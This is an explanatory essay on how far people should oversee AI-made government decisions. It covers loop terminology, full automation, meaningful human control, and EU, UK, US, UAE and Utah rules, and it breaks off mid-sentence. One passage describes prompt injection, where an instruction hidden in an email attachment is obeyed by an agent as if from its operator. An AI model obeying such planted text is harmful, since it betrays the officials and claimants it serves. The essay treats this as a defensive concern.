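# Human co-creation, human oversight and full automation in government decisions made with AI

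## The roles a person can have in a decision made with AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft policy, sort applications and decide individual claims. Human oversight covers monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping such a system, by anyone and at any stage. Lawyers, officials and researchers disagree about how much oversight a government decision needs. Some want an official to approve every decision before it takes effect. Others would have officials monitor the system without approving each decision, or would let the system decide routine cases alone. Another group wants officials and citizens involved much earlier, while the goals and rules are still undecided.

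A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000,000 claims a year, refuses 200,000 of them, and uses an AI system that is wrong in 3% of cases. If the office followed the system every time, it would make 30,000 wrong decisions a year, or roughly 120 every working day. Some would pay people who do not qualify, and others would refuse people who do. The overall error rate doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, but if the system erred as often on refusals as on awards, 6,000 of the 200,000 refusals would be wrong.

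### One claim under five arrangements

A warehouse worker injures her back, leaves her job and claims an incapacity benefit. A month later her old employer pays her for unused holiday. The AI system classifies that payment as wages, calculates that her income is above the limit and proposes a refusal, even though she qualifies.

If an official decides alone, no AI system is involved and the 3% figure doesn't apply. The official might see "holiday pay" beside the deposit on the bank statement and award the benefit, or miss it late on a Friday and refuse. Anyone judging the AI system's error rate needs to know how often officials make mistakes too.

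Human in the loop means that a person must act, usually by approving, before a system's output takes effect. The worker's claim now reaches the official with a proposed refusal, which takes effect only if the official approves it. The official can instead override the proposal, which means replacing it with a different decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, can prevent this. An official who has the bank statement open, reads "holiday pay" and approves the refusal anyway shows automation bias. The term does not apply if the screen shows only a monthly income total, because the official then has no evidence to weigh against the proposal, and looking at the same screen more carefully would not help.

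With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. About 4,000 claims go through each working day. The monitor watches refusal rates, reads a sample of files and can pause the system, but one misread payment barely changes the refusal rate. The worker gets her refusal letter, and the monitor learns of the fault only if it recurs often enough to show up in the rates or if her file happens to be in the sample. The same difficulty appears in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on robotic weapons that has an early set of definitions for the "loop" terms. The report counts some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Michael Boardman and David McNeish of the UK's defence research laboratory, lists reasons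 why live supervision can fail. A system may act too fast, there may be more systems than people can watch, or the information may be too complex to take in.

Under full automation, the system decides individual cases and carries out the decisions with no person involved before they take effect. The refusal goes out and the payments never start. An automated decision, in the ordinary sense, is one that a system makes without a person judging the case, so the monitored office makes automated decisions too. (Data protection lawyers make a finer distinction, asking whether a person's involvement was meaningful.) Much then depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. A right of appeal does the worker little good if her letter reads "income above limit" and leaves out which payment the system counted.

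In co-creation, officials, citizens or affected people work with an AI system to shape the goals, options, text or reasons of a decision. In the benefits office, caseworkers and former claimants might work through a draft income rule with the system months before the worker applies. Someone who has lost a job remembers that the last holiday pay tends to arrive late, and the group writes an exception. Or the office might send the worker its draft reasons so that she can correct the entry before anyone decides. Neither step determines who makes the final decision on her claim, so co-creation can be combined with any of the other four arrangements. For example, an office can write its rules with claimants and then automate every case.

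### Where in the process a person can act

A benefits decision begins long before anyone opens a file and can continue after the letter is sent. A person could have changed the result for the warehouse worker at each of five stages.

| Stage | What people do there | What could have helped the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Choose what the benefit is for and which errors are worse | A minister who fears wrongful refusals most orders a check before any refusal |
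| Writing rules | Turn the goals into tests for every claim | The income rule leaves out holiday pay from a job that has ended |
| Establishing facts | Gather and read the evidence | Someone asks the employer what the payment was |
| Deciding the case | Apply the rules to the facts | An official overrides the proposed refusal |
| Hearing the appeal | Look at a disputed decision again | A reviewer reverses the refusal, perhaps months later |

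People who speak of a human in the loop usually mean only the fourth stage. Boardman and McNeish observe that people who discuss the loop in military AI similarly focus on the moment of use. They argue that this view is too simple, because control also depends on the rules, design, testing and training that come before use and on the review that comes after.

The worker's case shows why the narrow use can mislead. The system misread a payment at the third stage, and by the fourth the mistake looked like a fact. The same concern has arisen over asylum claims in the UK, where caseworkers have used two generative AI tools (systems that produce text). Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) lists among its concerns the risk that inaccurate information from the tools enters the decision-making process without adequate safeguards. Decisions can then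 rest on wrong facts even if a caseworker makes every final one.

Some laws put the person at the fifth stage instead. Online platforms in the European Union may remove a post automatically, but the Digital Services Act requires suitably qualified staff to take part in handling complaints about removals. A contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) asked how this later intervention makes a decision legitimate, and whether it might be largely symbolic. A more basic limit is that an appeal protects the warehouse worker only if the worker brings one.

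Zeynep Engin, a researcher at University College London, objects to the loop terms on wider grounds. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) proposes replacing them with three scales: how much authority over the decision the machine has, how independently the process runs, and who answers for the result. These can vary separately. Two offices may both require an official to click before each refusal, but the official in one has the file and answers for the outcome, while the official in the other has neither the file nor any say over the system. Engin concedes that fixed categories are clearer to implement, and nobody has yet tested the three scales over time in real deployments. The loop terms remain a usable shorthand for describing an office, as long as whoever uses them also names the stage.

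### What machines can now take over

Older systems apply fixed rules. A programmer writes an instruction, for example to refuse any claim with income above the limit, and the same facts always give the same answer. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, contrast these systems with later ones that derive their decisions from data, often in ways that people cannot follow. A fixed-rule system can decide the worker's claim only after someone has turned her circumstances into numbers and ticked boxes, so people still do most of the fact-finding.

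Developers train a model on past claims, and it gives each new claim a predictive score, such as the estimated chance that the claimant has misreported income. Nobody writes the rule that produces the score, and an official may struggle to explain the score to the claimant. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, raised this concern in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group noted that smart systems were already classifying people and imposing fines without direct human intervention.

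Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce more of it, made it possible to automate work that had depended on people reading and writing. They can summarise a doctor's letter, draft the reasons for a refusal or suggest wording for the income rule, so they can be used in the second, third and fifth stages as well as the fourth. They also make a different kind of error. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) warns officials about hallucinations, which are answers that look true but are false. When a fixed-rule system gets a sum wrong, someone can inspect the rule, but a busy reader may not notice an invented sentence in a fluent summary.

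An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. An agent handling the worker's claim could request her bank statements, write to the employer, settle the income question and stop or start the payment. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. In older offices, a file often changed hands between those steps, and each handover gave someone a chance to check it. An agent can carry out all four steps without a handover.

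People can also manipulate agents through the documents the agents read. The UK Government describes prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in, say, an email attachment and the model follows it as though it came from its operator. It advised in February 2025 that a person must therefore review an agent's action before it happens. This protects the last step more than the earlier ones, because the reviewer may be relying on a summary that the agent wrote. Engin similarly writes that people who keep the formal authority to decide often depend on machine findings whose origin they cannot see.

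### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase that governments now use for good oversight began in a debate about weapons. In March 2013, a British minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. But according to a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the system could properly assess the rules of war.

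*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons, pointed out that some human always sets some of the parameters of a mission, so a bare promise of human control rules out very little. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and gave three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects, including why the object was suggested as a target. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to amount to more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. An official who clicks "approve" on every refusal an AI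 system proposes is in much the same position as someone who only presses that button.

Liu and Xu credit Article 36 with introducing the term, while Boardman and McNeish say only that the group first popularised it. By 2014 the term had become a central theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were leaving "over individual attacks" out of the phrase, which made it unclear whether they wanted control over each attack, over the weapon or over its critical functions.

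The diplomats have still not settled the matter. Their December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva gave the government experts another two years. Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that the conference left open whether any future rules will be binding.

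Meanwhile the idea had spread beyond the military. In February 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, developed a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and began to apply it to non-military systems such as self-driving cars. Van den Hoven was also the rapporteur for the statement that the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies published the following month. The group noted that the principle was first suggested for weapons, and argued more broadly that human dignity requires meaningful human intervention in matters that concern human beings.

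The fourth principle of the UK Government's playbook, in place by February 2025, is "You have meaningful human control at the right stages". Under this principle, departments are to have humans validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. When live review is impossible because the system answers instantly, as a chatbot does, they are to ensure human control at other points in development and use. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the European Union's own institutions, likewise advises matching the strength of oversight to the risk.

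This demand is looser than Article 36's. If Article 36's control "over individual attacks" were applied directly here, it would become control over individual claims, and an informed and accountable official would have to act on each of the 1,000,000. Under the British principle alone, the number of decisions officials must validate depends on what the office classes as high-risk. It is 200,000 a year if every refusal counts. If none does, the office could point to testing before launch, regular checks and a way for claimants to report problems, although data protection law sets its own limits.

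## The case for full automation

Supporters of full automation would let the benefits office's AI system decide routine claims, including many refusals, without an official checking them. They compare the system with the office without AI, where claims wait in a queue, two officials can read the same file differently, and nobody knows how often either official is wrong.

### Delay, inconsistency and repair

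Suppose the office receives 1,000,000 claims a year but its officials can decide only 950,000. After a year, 50,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant waits about 13 working days before anyone opens the file. After two years, the wait is about 26 working days. The warehouse worker's rent falls due while she waits. On this view, a slow decision harms her even if it is correct, so an approval step has to prevent enough errors to justify the time it adds.

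Supporters also argue that people with similar claims should get similar decisions. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and 88% before another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such unwanted variation in judgments "noise". In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he argues that an algorithm eliminates noise, because the same inputs always produce the same output, and that it can also reduce bias.

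In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein explain that the average squared error equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the spread of the errors). Suppose officials estimate claimants' monthly incomes correctly on average, but with a spread of £80 either way, while an AI system puts every income £50 too high. The officials' average squared error is 6,400 and the system's is 2,500, so the system is more accurate by this measure.

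The system is worse than an official for some claimants just below the income limit. Assuming officials' errors follow a bell curve, someone whose true income is £40 under the limit has roughly a 31% chance of being wrongly refused by an official, but the system refuses that person every time. Squared error counts overestimates and underestimates of income equally, but under a benefits rule an overestimate is much worse for the claimant.

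Supporters reasonably reply that a constant £50 error is easy to repair once someone finds it. A programmer can correct the calculation, run it again over the past year's refusals and identify everyone the mistake affected. If 300 officials each misread holiday pay in their own way, the office has to retrain them and reopen the files by hand. The office can also test the system before launch on thousands of old claims, changing only a name or a postcode to see whether the decision changes. Researchers use invented files to test human decision-makers in the same way, but on a much smaller scale.

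All of this depends on someone finding the fault. Until then, every claimant with late holiday pay loses, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same unlawful income-averaging method to calculate hundreds of thousands of debts. Consistency also depends on what the system records. If it files holiday pay under wages, it treats the warehouse worker like someone who is still employed, even though their cases are not alike.

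Sunstein's claim about noise fits fixed rules and predictive scores better than language models. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same model can summarise the same doctor's letter differently each time. An office can reduce this variation by fixing the model's settings and version. Patients with the same injury may still get different results if their doctors describe it in different words.

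### The bail study

The best-known evidence that a machine can outperform officials comes from New York's courts. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to release each defendant or keep them in jail before trial, and New York law required judges to consider only the risk of the defendant failing to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the current charge, the criminal record and other details in the file, then tested it on cases not used in training.

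The judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation that used the model's rankings to decide whom to detain, missed court dates fell by as much as 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the jail population could fall by as much as 41.9% with no rise in missed dates. Sunstein later used the study as an example of bias that an algorithm can correct, since the judges seemed to put too much weight on the current charge.

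But nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose two men have identical records, and a judge releases only the one whose family came to court. The model learns from the released man that people with this record tend to return to court, although the judge may have had good reason to think the other man would not.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and used the model to select some of them for detention until the release rate fell to that of a stricter judge. The model's selections prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' decisions did. However, this method can only test the effect of detaining more people. The 41.9%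 figure involves releasing people whom judges had jailed, so it relies on estimates of what they would have done. The researchers tested less favourable assumptions about these people and still found large gains.

The arrests in the study are more than a decade old, the model was far simpler than current systems, and no court released anyone on its advice. The study also dealt with a prediction that later events could confirm. No later event can show whether holiday pay should count as income, because that depends on what the rule means. A benefits office still has missing outcomes, though, because its records don't show the error when someone accepts a wrongful refusal and never appeals.

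### What American law might allow

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), law professor Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that US agencies could use machine learning under existing administrative law if they did so responsibly. They considered automated decisions on individual cases and, more speculatively, automated rule-making.

One possible obstacle is the constitutional limit on delegation. When Congress gives power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses that power. Coglianese and Lehr replied that a learning system cannot run until someone states its goal in mathematical terms, so officials would have to be more explicit than usual about what they want. Courts are also wary of delegation to private parties, who may serve their own interests. An algorithm has no such interests, although the company that supplies it might.

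Due process matters more to the warehouse worker. The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. Courts weigh three considerations: how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. Coglianese and Lehr argued that an accurate algorithm could do well on this test. If the system makes fewer mistakes than officials do, and an official's approval would catch few of the remaining mistakes, the second and third considerations both favour automation.

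Eldridge lost his case, partly because he could have a full hearing later and collect back payments if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, since people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited. The legal argument for holding the hearing after the decision is therefore weaker for the poorest claimants.

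Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions. Coglianese and Lehr thought an agency could generally satisfy the courts by explaining what a system was designed to achieve, what data it used and how well it performed in tests, without tracing how it reached each result. The warehouse worker could read all of that and still not know which payment the system had counted. They argue persuasively that US law doesn't forbid automation outright, but their argument depends on an agency having measured its error rates, and it doesn't settle whether automation would be good policy.

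### The Emirati plan

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) explicitly cites speed as a reason to automate. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The purpose, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, was "autonomous execution and decision-making", with lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. Ministers, directors general and agencies would be assessed on how well they adopted the change, how quickly they implemented the new standards and how well they had mastered AI tools.

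Those criteria reward adoption and leave out wrong decisions. The cabinet added targets in November, which the state news agency WAM reported in *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Agencies are to cut the time operations take by at least 50% and improve the "quality and accuracy" of their output by 90%. WAM gave no baseline for the 90% figure. That target could mean cutting an error rate from 3% to 0.3%, but an agency could also reach it on a looser measure of quality.

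The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) divides them into leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and people who will train others. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) reports that nine companies, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, joined the programme as partners in late November.

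Agencies' deployments so far are more modest than the April announcement. *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (Khaleej Times, May 2026) describes the first four federal agents, which handle procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The customer service agent helps staff respond faster rather than replacing them.

The 50% target is federal, but most of the working examples in WAM's survey of 30 October, *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), come from individual emirates. WAM gave no figure for progress towards the target. Abu Dhabi's public services app renews certain licences and medical appointments automatically. In July Ajman used an agent to renew a trade licence, which its government called a national first. Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 of its 21 services as autonomous, though 13 of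 those rely on a common system for reconciling payments. Mira, an assistant that is meant to let people access federal services by making requests in their own words, is due in March 2027.

Renewals are a sensible place to begin full automation because the government usually has the facts already and the answer is nearly always yes. Omar Al Olama, the UAE minister responsible for AI, has said that about 70% of services have some tolerance for AI, but that the risk of a mistake is too high in the other 30%. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* quotes him calling any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line". Every federal AI agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions, and people and AI systems audit the logs. This puts a human on the loop as long as the auditors can keep up.

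If officials apply the red line as Al Olama stated it, an agent could not refuse the warehouse worker's benefit. The line is harder to draw in other cases, because a shopkeeper's livelihood also depends on a trade licence that an agent might decline to renew. The plan therefore tests the automation of routine approvals, but there is little evidence yet about automating refusals.

### Automation by stages in Utah

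An office can also give up human approval gradually, as results come in. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). Utah is licensing a private service, not deciding claims itself, but a benefits office could use the same method.

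The patient scans their face with an app and enters a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve the prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the system sends prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them all afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample of at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

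Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement, gives two conditions that must be met before Nolla can advance, besides reaching the next number of patients. The system must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug.

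If the system misses no hard stops in a test of 100 patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). After 500 cases with no misses, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. In a benefits office with 1,000,000 claims, the same rate would affect 6,000 people.

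The 95% condition is also hard to reconcile with the argument from noise. If physicians often disagree with one another, a system could fail the test by being right when its reviewer is wrong, or pass it by repeating a mistake physicians commonly make. Utah would learn more by also tracking patients' outcomes. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla must send the state monthly figures, including any outcomes it has observed.

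Utah had already tried this approach with prescription renewals, through a company called Doctronic. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the system handled that class alone. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. Officials kept the pilot running but dropped two drugs. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

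The objection is strongest when serious errors are rare. If one patient in 1,000 gets a dangerous prescription, a random check of 10% of patients has only a one-in-ten chance of including that patient. Supporters answer that continuous review takes up physicians' time while other patients wait to see them. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that the state has long waits, high prices and too few health workers. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, asked whether people with melanoma want their dermatologists busy with basic acne. For a low-risk cream, the supporters' argument is stronger.

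### Whether appeals can supply the human face

Many people object that humans must be involved in government decisions, whatever the error rate. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies took a similar view when it tied human dignity to meaningful human intervention. Supporters of automation reply that humans can still handle appeals. The system would decide the large volume of initial claims, leaving officials more time for anyone who disagreed with the result.

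Utah offers some support for this reply. Doctronic designed its renewal system to pass uncertain cases to physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and Holland & Knight report that Nolla's patients can message a licensed physician at any time. But a claimant who is wrongly told "income above limit" may believe it, whereas a patient whose skin gets worse can see that something has gone wrong.

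Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 6,000 people a year and one in ten of them appeals. Then 5,400 of them don't get a human hearing. The office could encourage more appeals by writing clearer letters and letting people appeal with one click. But if half of the 200,000 people it refuses each year then appealed, officials would have 100,000 appeals to hear. At two hours each, that is full-time work for about 120 people, and any shortage of staff would bring back the queue that automation was supposed to remove.

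The official who hears the appeal also needs more than the system's summary. If the file lists the holiday pay as wages, even a kind and patient official may uphold the refusal. Officials who no longer decide ordinary claims may also gradually lose their sense of what one looks like.

The reply is stronger if the office doesn't rely on claimants to complain. Officials could check a random 2,000 refusals a year against the original bank statements and letters. If 3% were wrong and officials caught every error, they would find about 60 wrongful refusals, several of which might involve holiday pay. The office could then search all 200,000 refusals for the same mistake and pay people who had never appealed. This uses automation's main advantage, which is that a whole system can be corrected at once, but it misses one-off errors. It also does little for a claimant who wanted someone to listen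 to her before she was refused.

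## The case for a person who approves each decision

Random checks on past refusals might eventually have found the warehouse worker's holiday pay, but her rent was due long before that. People who favour prior approval want an official to review her claim before the office refuses it, and to have the power to decide it differently. They argue that an official can notice what is unusual about a case, explain the decision to the person it affects, and answer for it if it is wrong.

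### What an official adds

Reuben Binns, a researcher at the University of Oxford, bases the argument on individual justice in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). Individual justice means judging each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases as a trained model does. If 97 of every 100 employer payments in past claims were wages, a model that treats every such payment as wages is wrong about the other three, including the warehouse worker's holiday pay. The office could help her by adding a field for the date a job ended, but the next claimant with an unusual payment would need a different field, and the office won't know which one until something goes wrong. An official can read "holiday pay", see that she no longer has the job, and ask whether the income rule should apply to that payment.

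Binns concludes that only human judgement can provide individual justice. Part of this argument is out of date, because a current language model can also read "holiday pay" on a bank statement and compare it with the rule, even if no earlier claim looked like this one. Giving a model the authority to depart from a rule that gives a bad result is harder, because someone has to answer for the exception.

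An official who has worked through the file can also give reasons for her decision. She can tell the worker that she counted a particular deposit as wages, and the worker can reply that it was holiday pay. If the worker appeals, a tribunal can ask the official why she read the deposit that way, and a manager can retrain her. The ministry and the supplier can answer for the system's overall error rate, but probably nobody at either has looked at this worker's claim.

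Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with other values such as consistency. When officials look more closely at personal circumstances, there is more scope for the noise that Sunstein wants to remove.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that these considerations justify a general right to have a person decide. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines four possible grounds for one: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the worry that machine decisions are poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and harm to other people. Huq finds none of them sufficient. After all, an experienced official also judges by comparison with earlier claimants, and may write down reasons that had little to do with the decision. Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court,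 to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

A system is well calibrated if about 97% of the claims it rates as 97% likely to exceed the income limit do exceed it. Calibration would protect claimants as a group from a badly tested system, but it wouldn't help the warehouse worker, who is one of the other 3%. A right to a human decision wouldn't help her either if the human saw only a monthly total. Huq is right that a decision isn't better merely because a person made it. The argument for human approval is most convincing for refusals, and it holds only when the official has the evidence and the power to reach a different answer.

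If properly reviewing a claim takes 20 minutes, reviewing the 200,000 refusals would occupy about 40 full-time officials, and reviewing all 1,000,000 claims about 200. At one minute per refusal, two officials would be enough, but they would have time to do little more than click to approve each one.

### When a score already amounts to a decision

European limits on automated decisions are older than most of the technology now used to make them. France's data protection law of 1978 barred officials from relying solely on an automated profile for a decision that judged someone's behaviour. The European Union (EU) adopted a similar rule in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

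Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and decisions authorised by EU or national law that also protects the person's interests. A benefits office can't normally use the first two, because it has no contract with the claimant and someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent.

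The third exception leaves governments a lot of room. German social law, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. That rule could have helped the warehouse worker, but only if she knew to mention the holiday pay and somebody read what she wrote.

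Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22's restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by inventing a human role. They said the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that their part had been little more than symbolic.

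The leading judgment began with a refused loan in Germany. The applicant asked SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the loans before the court, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects.

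If the benefits office bought a fraud score from an outside company and officials nearly always followed it, the score could count as the decision under the ruling. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one office both runs the system and employs the officials, because the gap that worried the court is smaller.

Strong reliance is also hard to distinguish from justified agreement. If 6,000 of the 200,000 proposed refusals are wrong, officials who caught every error and made none of their own would agree with the system 97% of the time, while officials who approved everything would agree 100% of the time. Because these rates differ by only three percentage points, a court would also need to know what the officials read and how long they spent.

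The same court strengthened the claimant's position in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. For the warehouse worker, that could mean a letter explaining that, without the deposit from her old employer, her income would have been under the limit.

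### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The GDPR sets out when an office needs a person, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers whether that person can do the job. The Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and it must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

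Article 14 then lists five things that the person overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What the person must be able to do | What this could mean for the worker's claim |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | The supplier warns that the system often misreads payments from former employers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen asks for the official's own estimate of her income before it shows the proposal |
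| Interpret the output correctly | The screen names the deposit that put her over the limit |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The official awards the benefit |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The office halts all refusals on income grounds once someone finds the fault |

None of these duties requires an official to approve each claim. A monitor who watches refusal rates and has a stop button could satisfy many of them. Article 14 requires a check on every result only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

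The duty on automation bias is the most unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that companies will just display a notice, because the provider only has to enable people to "remain aware" of the bias. They would read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

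They also find that the duty to make officials aware of automation bias falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. Tiredness, workload and training all affect the bias, and the deployer controls much of that. Article 26 already requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the benefits office gives each official 200 files a day, the provider can do little to offset that through the design of the screen. A claimant would also struggle to prove a breach, because a single wrong approval doesn't show that the official was biased.

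Laux and Ruschemeier add that officials can become too suspicious of a system. Suppose officials caught all 6,000 wrongful refusals but also overturned 5% of the 194,000 correct ones. They would make 9,700 new mistakes, most of which would cost the government money rather than deprive a claimant of it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate such errors so that humans keep making the decisions.

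None of this binds the benefits office yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that postponed them came into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moves the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities.

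Systems already in use have longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for any system intended for public authorities. An office that started using its system in 2026 could run it for almost four years without meeting Article 14, unless someone significantly changed the design. Under the preamble to the amending law, the extra time also covers later copies of the same model. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout.

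### The UK's move from prohibition to permission

The UK kept the EU's prohibition after leaving the union, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

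The UK's version of the GDPR, which keeps its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now has four new articles. One of them, Article 22A, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

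Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. An organisation can make them only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. For other data, Article 22C generally allows automated decisions if the organisation gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

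Until ministers use that power, the most detailed account of the phrase comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 includes the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

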